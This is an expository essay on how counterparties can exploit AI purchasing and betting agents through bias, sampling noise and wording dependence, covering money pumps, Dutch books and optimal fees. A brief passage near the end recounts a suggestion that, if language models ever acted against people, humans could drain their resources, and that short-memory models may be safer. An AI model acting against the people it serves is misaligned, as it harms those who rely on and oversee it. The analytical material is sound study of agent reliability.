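# How biased and erratic AI decision-makers can be exploited

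## Bias, noise and dependence on wording

An AI agent that buys, sells, bets or negotiates for someone else can err by making the same mistake every time or by giving different answers to the same question. A counterparty who knows about a consistent mistake can design an offer to exploit it. An erratic agent looks harder to cheat, but it is also harder to audit because its decisions are hard to predict.

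The problem has become practical because people now hand such decisions to language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, mention negotiation, lending and household saving among the tasks on which these models act or advise. They also point out that nobody who delegates a decision can specify her preferences for every case in advance. The agent's own decision rule determines what happens in the cases she leaves out. Economists and computer scientists both use "decision rule" to mean roughly the mapping from the situations an agent faces to the choices it makes or the probabilities it states.

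### A purchasing agent and its failures

Take a firm that uses a language model to buy printer paper. Each morning its software assembles a prompt, the text that goes into the model, out of the firm's instructions and the day's offers from suppliers. The model accepts or rejects. A box is worth exactly £100 to the firm, since its regular wholesaler always sells at that price, so a faultless agent takes anything cheaper and refuses anything dearer. (All the figures for this firm are invented.)

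Suppose that every day the agent is willing to pay up to £105 for whichever offer is at the top of the list. This is systematic bias, an error that goes in the same direction each time the agent faces the same decision. Averaging the results of a hundred runs does not reduce it.

Another agent has no such habit, but its answers vary. When an engineer sends it the same prompt twenty times, with an offer at £101, it rejects the offer thirteen times and accepts it seven times. Variation between answers to an identical prompt is called sampling noise. Repetition does help here, because a majority vote over a hundred runs would almost always reject the offer.

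A third agent gives the same answer every time the engineer runs a given prompt. But it refuses a supplier's price when it is written as "£103 per box" and accepts the same price when it is written as "£103 a box". This is wording dependence, a change of answer caused by an irrelevant change in the prompt.

Judging whether an agent is consistent depends on which changes in wording count as irrelevant. *Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, which it defines as giving the same output under any change that preserves meaning. Its examples include changes to phrasing, prompt length, spurious cues and the user's background, except where that background bears on the task. For the paper buyer, changing "per box" to "a box" clearly preserves meaning, but adding "price held until Friday" does not, because the chance to wait has some value. An auditor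 who treated that phrase as padding would wrongly call a sensible agent inconsistent for responding to it.

The premium for the supplier listed first is both a systematic bias and a case of wording dependence. It is a bias because it always favours the same position. It also depends on wording, because list order has no bearing on the value of the paper, yet swapping the two suppliers moves the overpayment from one to the other. The overlap is not a problem, since exploitation depends on whether the error repeats and who controls what triggers it.

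### How temperature produces noise

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next. Software then draws one token at random, with the odds in favour of high scores. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. Buchanan and Foster give the standard rule. For a prompt x and a temperature τ, the probability of token i is

P(i | x, τ) = exp(uᵢ(x)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ(x)/τ)

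where uᵢ(x) is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the model's whole vocabulary. Say the purchasing agent must answer with a single token, "reject" scores 2, "accept" scores 1, and everything else scores too low to matter. At temperature 1 the agent rejects the offer 73% of the time. At 0.5 it rejects 88% of the time, and at 0.2 more than 99%. Raise the temperature to 2 and the figure drops to 62%. As the temperature approaches zero the agent always rejects, and as it grows without limit every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely, so that the output turns to gibberish.

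There is a second way to write the same rule, and for present purposes it is the more useful one:

Uᵢ = uᵢ(x) + τεᵢ

Each token gets its logit plus a random shock εᵢ, drawn independently from a standard Gumbel distribution, and the token with the highest total is chosen. Economists have used this setup, called a random utility model, to describe human choices since the 1970s. It separates bias, which comes from the logits, from noise, which comes from the shocks. The prompt determines the logits, and the temperature sets only the size of the shocks.

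A bias towards the first offer is part of the logits, so lowering the temperature does not remove it. Suppose that being listed first adds 1.5 to the score for "accept", bringing it to 2.5, while "reject" scores 2. The agent then overpays on 62% of mornings at temperature 1 and every morning at temperature 0. Changing "per box" to "a box" can also change the logits, because it changes the prompt.

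Most real agents write out some reasoning before they decide, rather than answering in one token. Each token of that reasoning is drawn at random, and an early draw can change the whole argument. The formula then applies at each step, and the probability of acceptance depends on all the paths the reasoning might take.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, argues that setting the temperature to zero hides a model's uncertainty without removing it. An agent that leans 51 to 49 towards acceptance will look as decided as one that leans 99 to 1. Messing adds that, over a long stretch of reasoning, always taking the top-scoring token can lock in early choices that do not reflect the broader spread of answers. The output at zero is also not perfectly repeatable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defined temperature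 in its early-2025 documentation as the "amount of randomness injected into the response" and warned that even at 0.0 the results would not be fully deterministic.

A firm may be unable to change its model's temperature. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error when a request sets the temperature to anything but the default. A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT-5 models*, quotes a similar error from a GPT-5 model that accepts only the value 1. A firm whose agent runs on one of these models cannot reduce the noise by lowering the temperature, and can only measure it, by sending the same prompt many times.

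### Why wording dependence is the awkward case

An overseer, such as the firm's auditor, tries to establish the agent's decision rule and correct it. An adversary is a counterparty who chooses offers, bets or wording to profit from the agent's mistakes. Wording dependence is awkward because an overseer and an adversary can reasonably reach opposite views of how predictable the same agent is.

Suppose an auditor writes ten phrasings of one offer at £103 and runs each phrasing ten times on two agents. Each agent accepts 50 times out of 100. The first accepts about half the time under every phrasing, while the second accepts all ten times under five of the phrasings and never under the other five. If the auditor records only the totals, the agents look equally erratic. But a supplier can sell to the second agent at £103 every day by choosing a phrasing that works, whereas with the first it has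 about a 50% chance of a sale however it words the offer.

The arithmetic behind this is short. Write pᵥ for the acceptance rate under phrasing v and p for the average over all phrasings. If the auditor picks a phrasing at random and runs it once, the variance of the answer (counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0) splits in two:

p(1 − p) = average of pᵥ(1 − pᵥ) + variance of pᵥ

The left side is 0.25 for both agents. Nearly all of this comes from the first term on the right, sampling noise, for the coin-flipper, and all of it comes from the second term, wording dependence, for the other agent. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits variance in the same way for test questions, separating the variance between questions from the "prediction variance" of a model's answers to one question.

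Messing builds a fuller version for language models that grade or label text, with separate terms for the item, the phrasing, the temperature, the model and the repeated call. The phrasing term's contribution to the error of the overall average shrinks as the number of phrasings grows, but repeating identical calls doesn't reduce it. An overseer who wants a good estimate of average behaviour should therefore spread her calls over many phrasings. This is sound advice for a benchmark score, but because a supplier never has to deal with the average, it offers poor protection against one.

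Researchers can separate the effects of wording from random variation in a model's answers. The simplest way is to turn sampling off. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), which examines language models that judge between options, made its locally hosted models always choose the top-scoring token, so any change in a verdict had to come from the change in the text. When sampling has to stay on, researchers can use a control group. *BiAxisBias* (2026) compares answers to three equivalent wordings with answers to three identical calls. The two groups must be the same size because more attempts give more chances to observe a change of answer.

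Conversely, wording dependence can be mistaken for a settled bias. An auditor who tests only "£103 a box" sees an agent that overpays every time. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) designed a measure for this problem in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*. They ask a model a question 30 times in one wording and record the share of the most common answer. Then they ask the same question in 30 everyday scenarios and record how often that answer comes back. Their score is the product of the two shares. When one answer dominates under the original wording, they call the bias "deep" if the score is high and "shallow" if it is low. A shallow bias is roughly wording dependence that a single-prompt test would mistake for systematic bias.

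The measure does not isolate the effect of wording, though. The model is called only once per scenario, with sampling on, so a departure from the usual answer could come from the scenario or from random sampling. The scenarios also differ in more than wording. A number that suits a raffle ticket may not suit another purpose, so a different answer may be reasonable.

### Coherence is a separate matter

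The classic arguments about exploitation depend on coherence, which is easy to confuse with accuracy. Stated probabilities are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability, and choices are coherent if they fit a single preference ordering.

A biased agent can still be coherent. Suppose a supplier delivers late on 10% of orders, but the purchasing agent always puts the chance of lateness at 30% and the chance of punctual delivery at 70%. The agent errs in the same direction every time, but its two probabilities add up to one and it is coherent. A consistently cautious agent can be coherent too. If it pays £104 for guaranteed delivery when it could pay £100 and run a small risk of delay, it may be more cautious than the firm would like, but a single preference ordering can still account for all its choices. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) notes that an agent that satisfies all the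 axioms of expected utility acts on some well-defined set of beliefs and some well-defined goals, "but both could be terrible". Coherence is easier to check than accuracy, however, because an overseer needs only the agent's own answers and doesn't have to wait to see which deliveries arrive late.

An agent can also be unbiased but incoherent. Suppose another agent's estimates are right on average, at 10% for late and 90% for punctual, but vary slightly from call to call. On one call it gives 13% and 84%, which is incoherent because the two add up to 97% rather than 100%. Incoherence is what makes it possible to exploit an agent with a Dutch book (a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's stated probabilities, that loses it money whatever happens) or a money pump (a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to where it started with less money).

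| | Coherent | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | Always too cautious or too pessimistic, in a way that one set of beliefs and preferences explains | Always prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| **Unstable** | Cautious in one run and bold in the next, but consistent within each run | Gives probabilities that fail to add up, by a different amount each time |

Coherence is a property of a set of answers, so whether an unstable agent counts as coherent depends on which answers the overseer groups together. An agent that is cautious on Monday and bold on Tuesday can be coherent on each day but incoherent across both. Andrews proposes testing answers in batches, keeping the model in the same role throughout, and counting contradictions between paraphrases of the same problem as violations of coherence.

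By that standard, the "per box" agent is stable but incoherent. So is the agent that overpays for the top of the list, since reordering two equal offers reverses its preference between them. One could defend either agent by treating "A, listed first" and "A, listed second" as different goods, but distinctions that fine would make almost any behaviour count as coherent.

### The claim under test

The exploitability of a flaw is how much more a best-responding opponent gains from the agent than it would from one without the flaw. A best-responding opponent does whatever benefits it most, given how the agent behaves. A supplier who can get to the top of the paper buyer's list sells at £105, where a faultless agent would have paid at most £100, so the flaw is worth £5 a box to that supplier. A supplier who can't influence the order of the list, or doesn't know that it matters, gains less. Exploitability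 is narrower than harm, because a flaw can hurt the firm without helping an adversary. If the noisy agent turns down a bargain at £95, for example, the firm loses £5, but an adversary may gain nothing.

According to a common claim about such agents, an adversary who has learned the direction of a bias can build offers around it, but noise is hard to exploit because nobody can predict a random answer. Noise is also said to make decisions hard to verify, because an overseer who sees an odd decision cannot tell whether a faulty rule or chance produced it. Dependence on wording fits this claim poorly, because its effects can be regular enough for an adversary to exploit while leaving an overseer as uncertain as noise would.

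The three parts need different evidence. For targeting, theorems about money pumps and Dutch books establish what a stable and incoherent agent could lose, given assumptions about which trades it will accept. Experiments can test whether language models' errors are that stable. Trials against live counterparties and records of agents in use can show whether anyone actually profits from those errors. The part about noise needs a theory of what a trader can take from someone who chooses at random, and of games in which one player tries to predict another. Much depends on whether the adversary must guess the agent's next answer or can keep asking until it gets the one it wants. Verification is mostly a statistical problem of how many decisions an overseer must observe to recover a rule from noisy behaviour, and which rules she could not tell apart however many she observed.

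## How money pumps and Dutch books exploit a stable rule

### A cycle among three suppliers

Suppose the paper firm's agent compares suppliers on price, delivery speed and quality, and prefers whichever of two suppliers wins on at least two of these. Supplier A is the cheapest, then B, then C. B delivers fastest, then C, then A. C's paper is the best, then A's, then B's. The agent therefore prefers A to B (on price and quality), B to C (on price and speed) and C to A (on speed and quality). The rule involves no randomness, and each comparison looks sensible on its own. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) cites an example of this form from 1954.

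The agent holds a contract with A for next month's paper, and a broker holds equivalent contracts with B and C. The agent will pay £1 to swap any contract for one it prefers.

| Offer | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | £1 |
| 2 | C | B | £2 |
| 3 | B | A | £3 |

After three swaps, the agent has its original contract back and has lost £3. The broker holds B and C again, so he can repeat the cycle. A hundred cycles earn him £300, and he doesn't need to know anything about paper to do this.

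The money pump works only if the agent will pay something to get what it prefers. Gustafsson assumes that a rational agent would always pay at least a tiny amount. If even the smallest coin is too much, he lets the exploiter attach a small chance of a fee to the swap. The exploiter then takes money only some of the time but still risks nothing.

### Probabilities that add up to too much

A Dutch book exploits an agent's stated probabilities, much as a money pump exploits its preferences. The betting rate links a probability to a price. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, defines it as the ratio of price to prize at which an agent would take either side of a bet. An agent that puts the chance of a late delivery at 0.55 will pay 55p for a ticket that returns £1 if the delivery is late, and will sell the same ticket for 55p. Rabinowicz notes that this is realistic only for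 moderate sums, where twice the money is worth about twice as much to the agent.

Suppose the agent always gives a probability of 0.55 that the paper will be late and 0.55 that it will be on time. A bookmaker sells it a ticket on each outcome for 55p, and the winning ticket pays £1. The agent spends £1.10 and gets back £1, so it loses 10p whether the paper is late or on time. If it had stated 0.45 for each, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from it for 90p and collected £1.

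The philosopher Frank Ramsey observed that a cunning bettor could make a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, against anyone whose beliefs broke the laws of probability. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave the idea its standard mathematical form. Under the two-way version of his theorem now in common use, an agent that will buy or sell any bet at its stated probabilities is open to a Dutch book if and only if those probabilities break the laws.

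The proof of the "only then" is short. If the agent's probabilities are coherent, every bet at those prices has an average gain of zero according to those probabilities, and so does any bundle of such bets. A bundle that lost money in every possible case would have a negative average gain, so no such bundle exists.

### Coherent probabilities that are wrong

An agent that always states 0.70 for "late" and 0.30 for "on time" is coherent, so nobody can make a Dutch book against it. But if the true chances are 0.60 and 0.40, a counterparty who knows them can sell the agent a £1 ticket on "late" for 70p. He pays out 60p on average and keeps 10p, as much as the bookmaker made from the incoherent agent.

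His profit is less secure, though, because he loses 30p on six tickets in ten and gains 70p on the other four. Over 100 independent deliveries he expects to make £10, with a less than 2% chance of losing money overall.

He also needs better information than the agent has. A trader who shares its estimate of 0.70 has no reason to bet, and one who wrongly believes the chance is 0.80 will buy tickets from the agent and lose 10p on each, on average. He only needs to know that the true chance is below 0.70. This condition is easy to meet in commerce, because a supplier usually knows more about its own punctuality than its customers do.

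Philosophers who write about money pumps exclude cases in which the exploiter knows something the agent doesn't. Gustafsson excludes them because losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. This restriction is right for a test of rationality, but an agent can pass the test and still lose money every week to a supplier who has kept better records.

### What the exploiter needs

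To run the pump, the broker must know the cycle. A stable rule makes this easy because he needs to see the agent choose only once from each pair, though an agent that deals with thirty suppliers has 435 pairs to compare. He must also control the order of offers, so that the agent sees C while it holds A, and B while it holds C. If the firm's software showed the agent all three contracts at once, the broker would have to find out how the agent chooses when every option loses to another.

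The agent must also fail to learn from earlier trades. A human buyer would probably notice after a cycle or two, and Gustafsson mentions an empirical finding that people do not let anyone pump them continuously. But the assumption fits some software. A language model that starts each morning with a fresh prompt has no record of yesterday's swaps unless the firm's software supplies one.

A Dutch book is easier for the exploiter, who can sell both tickets in one sitting, before the agent can learn. But the agent must judge each ticket separately, because the two together amount to an offer to sell it £1 for £1.10. Rabinowicz argues that all the standard devices likewise work only on what he calls a disunified agent, one that decides on offers one by one when it could decide on the whole package. He therefore reads the arguments as conditional advice that anyone who means to decide things separately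 should be coherent. Deciding jointly is fairly easy when the offers arrive together but much harder when they are spread over time, because the agent must settle its answers to future offers in advance and then keep to them.

### Foresight

An agent that knows the broker's schedule can work backwards from the last offer (backward induction). If it held B at the third offer, it would pay to swap it for A. So if it accepted B at the second offer, it would end up with A and be £3 poorer, whereas if it refused, it would keep C and be £1 poorer. It prefers C to A, so it would refuse. The first offer is therefore a choice between keeping A for nothing and getting C for £1, and the agent pays the £1. The broker makes one sale, and the agent ends up with a contract it prefers to its original one.

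Gustafsson concedes that foresight defeats the standard pump. He answers with a different schedule, the Upfront Money Pump, which the broker could announce like this:

1. Pay me £1 now, keep contract A, and I will leave.
2. If you refuse, I will offer you B for A at no charge, and leave if you accept.
3. If you refuse that too, I will offer you C for A at no charge, and then leave whatever you decide.

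The agent would take C at the last offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and paying £1 to keep A. The agent prefers A even at that price, so it pays for a contract it already had and could have kept by refusing all three offers.

This schedule also answers a technical objection to backward induction. Earlier pumps for far-sighted agents relied on predictions of what the agent would do after an irrational choice, when it might no longer trust itself to choose well. In the Upfront Money Pump, every choice that backward induction recommends ends the dealing, so Gustafsson needs to assume only that the agent chooses rationally as long as it has made no irrational choice before. With a longer, similar schedule, he gets an agent to pay over $1,000,000 at the first step, provided that small bonuses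 do not change its preferences.

A short-sighted agent would do rather well under the same schedule. It would see no reason to pay £1 for what it already holds, would refuse B because it prefers A, and would then take C for free. So the broker has to know both what the agent prefers and how far ahead it looks. If he guesses wrong, he makes £1 instead of the £300 he hoped for, or gives away a swap he could have charged for.

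### Resolve

Another defence is to make a plan and stick to it. A resolute agent facing the Upfront Money Pump decides at the start to refuse every offer, does so, and keeps A without paying. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how this might work and rejects all of them.

If the agent sticks to the plan while preferring to deviate, he argues, it acts irrationally at that moment. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, it has given up its cyclic preferences, as the money-pump argument recommended. It might bind itself so that it can't deviate, but the original problem did not include that option, and an exploiter could attach a cost to it. He counts a higher-order desire for steadfastness among the agent's ordinary preferences. If the agent dislikes being pumped, it cares about a sunk cost, because by the time it could act on that dislike, the free contract is no longer available.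 The mildest version has the agent keep to a plan only when it doesn't prefer to deviate, which doesn't help here because the agent prefers C at the last offer.

These replies work better as philosophy than as predictions of anyone's losses. Gustafsson wants to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, and he says he is not defending money pumps as effective ways to make money. A firm cares more about whether it will lose money. Its engineer could add a few lines of code that reject any fee for a contract the firm already holds or has given up in the same round of trading. Both of the broker's schedules would then fail, even though the agent's preferences would be as cyclic as before.

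Gustafsson's exchange with the philosopher Arif Ahmed involves the same difference. Ahmed proposed that an agent with cyclic preferences could refuse any step that might lead to an outcome it would not have chosen from the full set of options. He argued that such an agent avoids exploitation even if backward induction shows it to be irrational. Gustafsson rightly calls this irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are irrational, but avoiding exploitation is what matters to the firm.

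### Do the theorems force agents to be coherent?

Writers on AI safety have often concluded from money pumps and Dutch books that a sufficiently advanced agent would maximise expected utility. An agent does this if it ranks options by the value of their possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Theorems supposedly prove that any agent whose choices do not fit this pattern will end up with less than it could have had, and these writers argue that an advanced enough agent would avoid such losses.

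Critics answer that there are no such theorems. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit the pattern if and only if they satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), but it does not involve losses. De Finetti's theorem is about losses, but it constrains only probabilities. The complete class theorem does connect avoidable losses with expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments are meant to fill this gap, but they are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions about how the agent will choose.

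Most of the dispute is about completeness, the requirement that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Suppose the agent has no preference between A (cheap and slow) and B (expensive and fast), and a £1 discount on either doesn't make it prefer that one. This is a gap in its preferences, since an indifferent agent would prefer the discounted option. A broker might swap it from A to B, and then back to A for a £1 fee, leaving it with what it started with minus £1. The agent's preferences allow both swaps but don't require them. It could adopt a policy of never taking an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, this policy protects it from every pump of this type and never makes it act against a preference.

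Gustafsson objects that an agent could deviate from a similar policy without being irrational. He may be right, but the critics need only show that an agent could follow the policy, and engineers could presumably train one to do so. This reply matters because his arguments for the other three axioms all assume completeness.

Defenders have replied that the critics define "coherence theorem" too narrowly. For instance, it is easy to prove that if an agent has a price for every possible swap, and no series of swaps that returns it to where it started can lose it money, then its preferences contain no cycle. The critics accept the proof but note that an agent without cycles can still be far from maximising expected utility. Some defenders also say that any plain-English summary would leave out details like the missing premises. The critics think the omission is serious because completeness and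 transitivity are much of what the argument was meant to establish.

A more substantial reply is that an agent that might face many different trades, depending on events outside its control, would have to fill the gaps in its preferences in advance or risk a worse result than it could have had. The critics answer that the agent can predict its own choices at each point it might reach and apply the policy there. An unexpected offer may make it regret an earlier choice, but this can also happen to an agent with complete preferences.

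The critics seem to have the stronger argument on the general claim. But their argument does not justify the paper buyer's preferences, because the buyer has a strict preference in each of its three comparisons and Gustafsson's case against cycles does not depend on completeness.

### Are language models bound to be exploitable?

The incoherent agents so far have been hypothetical. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that every language model is incoherent because of how it produces answers. A coherent forecaster torn between several views averages them, whereas a language model outputs an answer that is likely to come next, and the most likely answers to related questions can come from different views.

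His example has three views of two events that cannot both happen. For the paper firm, these could be a delivery arriving late and the same delivery getting lost. The weights are the probabilities the model gives to each view when it answers.

| | Weight | Late | Lost | Late or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| View 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| View 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
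| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

A model that always gives its most likely answer follows view 1 on "late" and on "lost". On "late or lost", the other two views give the same answer, and their combined weight of 0.6 exceeds view 1's 0.4. With tickets that pay $100, the model buys "late" for $30 and "lost" for $40, and sells "late or lost" for $30. It must pay out on the third ticket whatever it wins on the first two, so it always loses $40.

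Goldstein builds a money pump in the same way. The model puts a weight of 0.4 on the ordering A, B, C and 0.2 on each of B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. It then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with a weight of 0.6. Picking the most likely answer is a majority vote among orderings, which can produce a cycle, as the paper buyer's two-out-of-three rule does. Goldstein adds that if the model samples its answers instead, it can contradict itself whenever two orderings have any weight.

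He states two assumptions that the argument needs. The first is semantic coherence, which means the probabilities of answers to related questions must all derive from one underlying set of views, as they do in the table. The second is that the model is uncertain enough about likelihoods and preferences. He makes the second assumption precise for probabilities in a footnote. The most likely view must have a weight below 0.5, and the remaining views must differ on the separate events but agree on the combination.

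The word "never" in his title is broader than those conditions justify. If view 1 had a weight of 0.6, the model would follow it on all three questions and be coherent. Spreading the weight over many orderings does not guarantee a cycle either. If every ordering ranks suppliers by how close they come to some ideal point on a single scale, such as from cheap and slow to expensive and fast, then majority comparisons never form a cycle, ties aside. This is a standard result in voting theory.

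Goldstein considers whether a model might be certain of its likelihoods. He replies that training penalises extreme predictions, and that human text about likelihood is as varied as text about anything else. But his condition fails once a single coherent view has more than half the weight, which is well short of certainty. A model that worked out the average before answering could put most of its weight on 21%. He also treats later training, in which people or programs reward good answers, as irrelevant to the argument. But such training discourages a model from reproducing the variety of opinion in its source text, which is his main ground for expecting uncertainty.

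He also considers giving up semantic coherence. A model could answer some questions first and then force its remaining answers to fit, so that after saying "no" to A and "no" to B, it would have to say "no" to "A or B". He thinks this is possible in principle, but that the model would then predict human text less accurately.

Another response is to look for coherence inside the model. Hofweber, Hase, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2024) read a model's degree of belief from its next-token probabilities, and argue that norms of coherence apply to some language models. As Goldstein describes their method, the degree of belief in a claim is roughly the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the claim is true, as a share of the combined probability of "yes" and "no". He objects that these internal numbers do not combine with desires to produce action, as beliefs should. Whether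 the model can be exploited depends on which number sets the price. If the firm's software took its betting prices from the probability of "yes", and the model was semantically coherent as Goldstein assumes, the prices would add up correctly and there would be no Dutch book. His result depends on asking the model to name a figure and using that figure as the betting price.

The response Goldstein takes most seriously concerns memory. In all his examples, the model gets each question in a separate conversation. Within a single conversation, the model has access to its earlier answers of 30% for "late" and 40% for "lost", and a capable model will answer 70% for "late or lost". Goldstein accepts that nothing then prevents coherence in principle. This is Rabinowicz's point about deciding separately, and it means the exploiter must also be able to start a new conversation for each bet.

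Some evidence suggests that cycles are not guaranteed. Andrews cites Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who found that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility. He also cites Qiu and colleagues (2026), who found that language models misapply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, but improve dramatically when trained on the predictions of a model that applies it correctly. A model that largely satisfies the axioms may still violate them sometimes, and a broker needs only one cycle. But he has to find it, and Goldstein himself leaves open how common such failures are in choices between actions.

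Goldstein suggests that if language models ever acted against people, people could exploit this weakness to drain the models' resources with repeated offers, even if the models had information about the trick. He says this would fail against a model that could still access its earlier answers, so he suggests that models with short memories may be safer.

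## What a trader can take from a random chooser

The brokers and bookmakers so far have relied on errors that repeat. An agent that chooses partly at random looks safer, because nobody knows what it will do next. But a trader doesn't always need to know which of his offers the agent will accept. If an acceptance earns him money and a refusal costs him nothing, he can simply keep making offers. (The calculations below are this section's own, except where the text names a source for them.)

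### Charging for a swap between equal goods

The random utility model behind temperature sampling shows how much he can earn this way. Suppose the paper firm's agent holds a contract with supplier A. A trader offers to swap it for a contract with B, which is worth exactly as much to the firm, for a fee f. Keeping A scores v + tε₁ and swapping scores v − f + tε₂, where v is the value of either contract, the ε terms are independent Gumbel shocks, and t is the noise scale in pounds. The agent picks the higher score. The difference between two such shocks has a logistic distribution, so the chance that the agent swaps has what economists call the logit form:

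P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(f/t))

For a model that answers in one token, t is the temperature divided by the amount £1 of value adds to an option's logit, so halving the temperature halves t.

The trader's expected take per offer is f / (1 + exp(f/t)). A higher fee earns more from each acceptance but makes acceptance less likely. Write x for f/t. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(x − 1)eˣ = 1

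which has the solution x ≈ 1.28. The best fee is therefore about 1.28t. The agent accepts it about 22% of the time, and the trader expects about 0.28t per offer. Work on pricing uses the same mathematics. Aravindakshan and Ratchford (2014), in *Solving Logit Models with LambertW*, derive a monopolist's best price when demand has the logit form, and Nayeem, Abbaas and colleagues (2025), in *An exact pricing algorithm for revenue maximization under the logit demand function*, also find an exact solution. Both use the Lambert W function, the inverse of weʷ. In that notation, x is 1 + W(1/e).

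With a noise scale of £2, the trader's options look like this:

| Fee | Chance of acceptance | Expected take per offer |
|---|---|---|
| £1.00 | 38% | 38p |
| £2.56 | 22% | 56p |
| £5.00 | 8% | 38p |
| £10.00 | 0.7% | 7p |

After accepting two offers, the agent has its contract with A again and is £5.12 poorer. This is a money pump, even though the agent's underlying values contain no cycle. The trader never loses money on a sale. He can't predict which offers the agent will accept, but over 100 offers at the best fee he expects to make about £56, with a standard deviation of about £11.

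Suppose an agent has no noise but overpays by a fixed amount d on every offer. A trader who knows d can charge just under it and earn almost d each time, so a constant error of 56p is as profitable for him as a noise scale t of £2. But the noise is a much larger error, because the difference between the two shocks has a standard deviation of 1.81t, or £3.63. A constant error of that size would earn him about that much per offer, so by this measure noise costs the agent about 15% as much as bias of the same size.

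However, the trader needs to know less about a noisy agent than about a biased one. He earns nothing if he asks the biased agent for slightly more than d, but asking the noisy agent for £1 or £5 when the best fee is £2.56 still earns him about two-thirds of the maximum.

The firm could ask its model five times and take the majority answer. At a fee of £2.56, this would cut the chance of acceptance from 22% to 7%. The trader would then lower his fee to about £1.30, which the majority would accept about 22% of the time. He would earn 29p per offer, so the firm's loss would roughly halve.

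### How noisy are real choosers?

Buchanan and Foster asked language models to choose between investment portfolios and estimated how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. At temperature 1, their estimates convert to a noise scale of about 0.7 percentage points of risk-adjusted return for Google's openly released Gemma 4 31B and about 2.6 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o. By the formula, a trader could expect to gain about 0.2 points per offer from Gemma and about 0.7 from GPT-4o. The noise scale for Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B is about 26 points. Expected returns in the test ranged only from 2% to 18%, so the model chose almost at random between portfolios of similar value.

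These conversions are rough. The estimate for GPT-4o combines answers from both orders of presentation, but the fitted formula has no term for position, so some of the apparent noise may be a fixed response to order. When the two portfolios were identical, GPT-4o chose the same label more than 99% of the time, whereas a random chooser would have picked each label about half the time.

The noise scale may also differ from one pair of options to another. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026), a paper on choices between lotteries, allows for this in its general version of the logit model. An agent might be fairly steady when it compares two prices and erratic when it compares two long contracts with different penalty clauses. A trader would then offer swaps between long contracts, and an estimate based on the agent's average noise would understate his profit.

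Tests of coherence can miss this weakness. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, propose a way to rank random choosers by how rational they are. For a given cut-off, say 50%, they list the options in each menu that the agent chooses at least half as often as the one it chooses most often. The agent passes at that cut-off if a preference ordering, possibly an incomplete one, could have produced those lists. An agent is at least as rational as another if it passes at every cut-off where the other does.

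A chooser that follows the logit formula passes at every cut-off, so it ranks as maximally rational. So does an agent that picks from every menu with equal probability, because it behaves as if it were indifferent between all the options. But half the time, such an agent would pay £1,000 to swap a contract for an equal one. The ranking does detect other kinds of randomness. Ok and Tserenjigmid describe a politician who tosses a coin to decide whether to act as a committed republican or a committed socialist, and show that choosers of this type can rank at the very bottom. Their definition of rationality as consistency between choices from small and large menus is reasonable, but it does not measure what a trader can take.

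### Bets and the order of moves

How much a trader can take from bets depends largely on whether he chooses his side before or after he sees the agent's answer. Suppose the agent quotes one price for a £1 ticket on "late" and another for a £1 ticket on "on time", and will buy or sell at either price. Each quote equals the true probability plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5p.

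A bookmaker who sees both quotes before he trades can make a Dutch book whether they add up to more or less than £1, and his profit is the gap between the total and £1. The error in the total has a standard deviation of 5p × √2, or 7.1p. The average size of a normal error is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so his guaranteed profit averages 5.6p.

If the agent's errors are random, a bookmaker who must commit to buying or selling before seeing its two quotes can expect no profit, since the quotes are as likely to total less than £1 as more. If each quote is instead always 5p too high, a bookmaker who knows the direction of the error can commit to selling in advance and make 10p every time.

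| Agent's error | Bookmaker sees both quotes first | Bookmaker commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise, standard deviation 5p | 5.6p | 0 |
| The same noise, with five answers averaged for each quote | 2.5p | 0 |
| Constant error of +5p | 10p | 10p |

Averaging five answers divides the standard deviation by √5, which reduces the bookmaker's guaranteed profit to 2.5p. Averaging does not reduce the constant error or any error that the wording of the prompt adds to all five answers.

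The bookmaker can also profit from repeated quotes. If he asks for the price of the "late" ticket 20 times and the agent honours every quote, he can buy at the lowest and sell at the highest without knowing the true chance of a late delivery. The expected gap between the two is about 19p, nearly twice what he could lock in from the constant error.

The firm can prevent this by treating a quote as provisional and asking the model again when the bookmaker places his bet. He then can't use the quote he saw to predict the error in the price he will get. But if he can attach a condition, such as "sell both only if the total is above £1", he regains the advantage of moving second.

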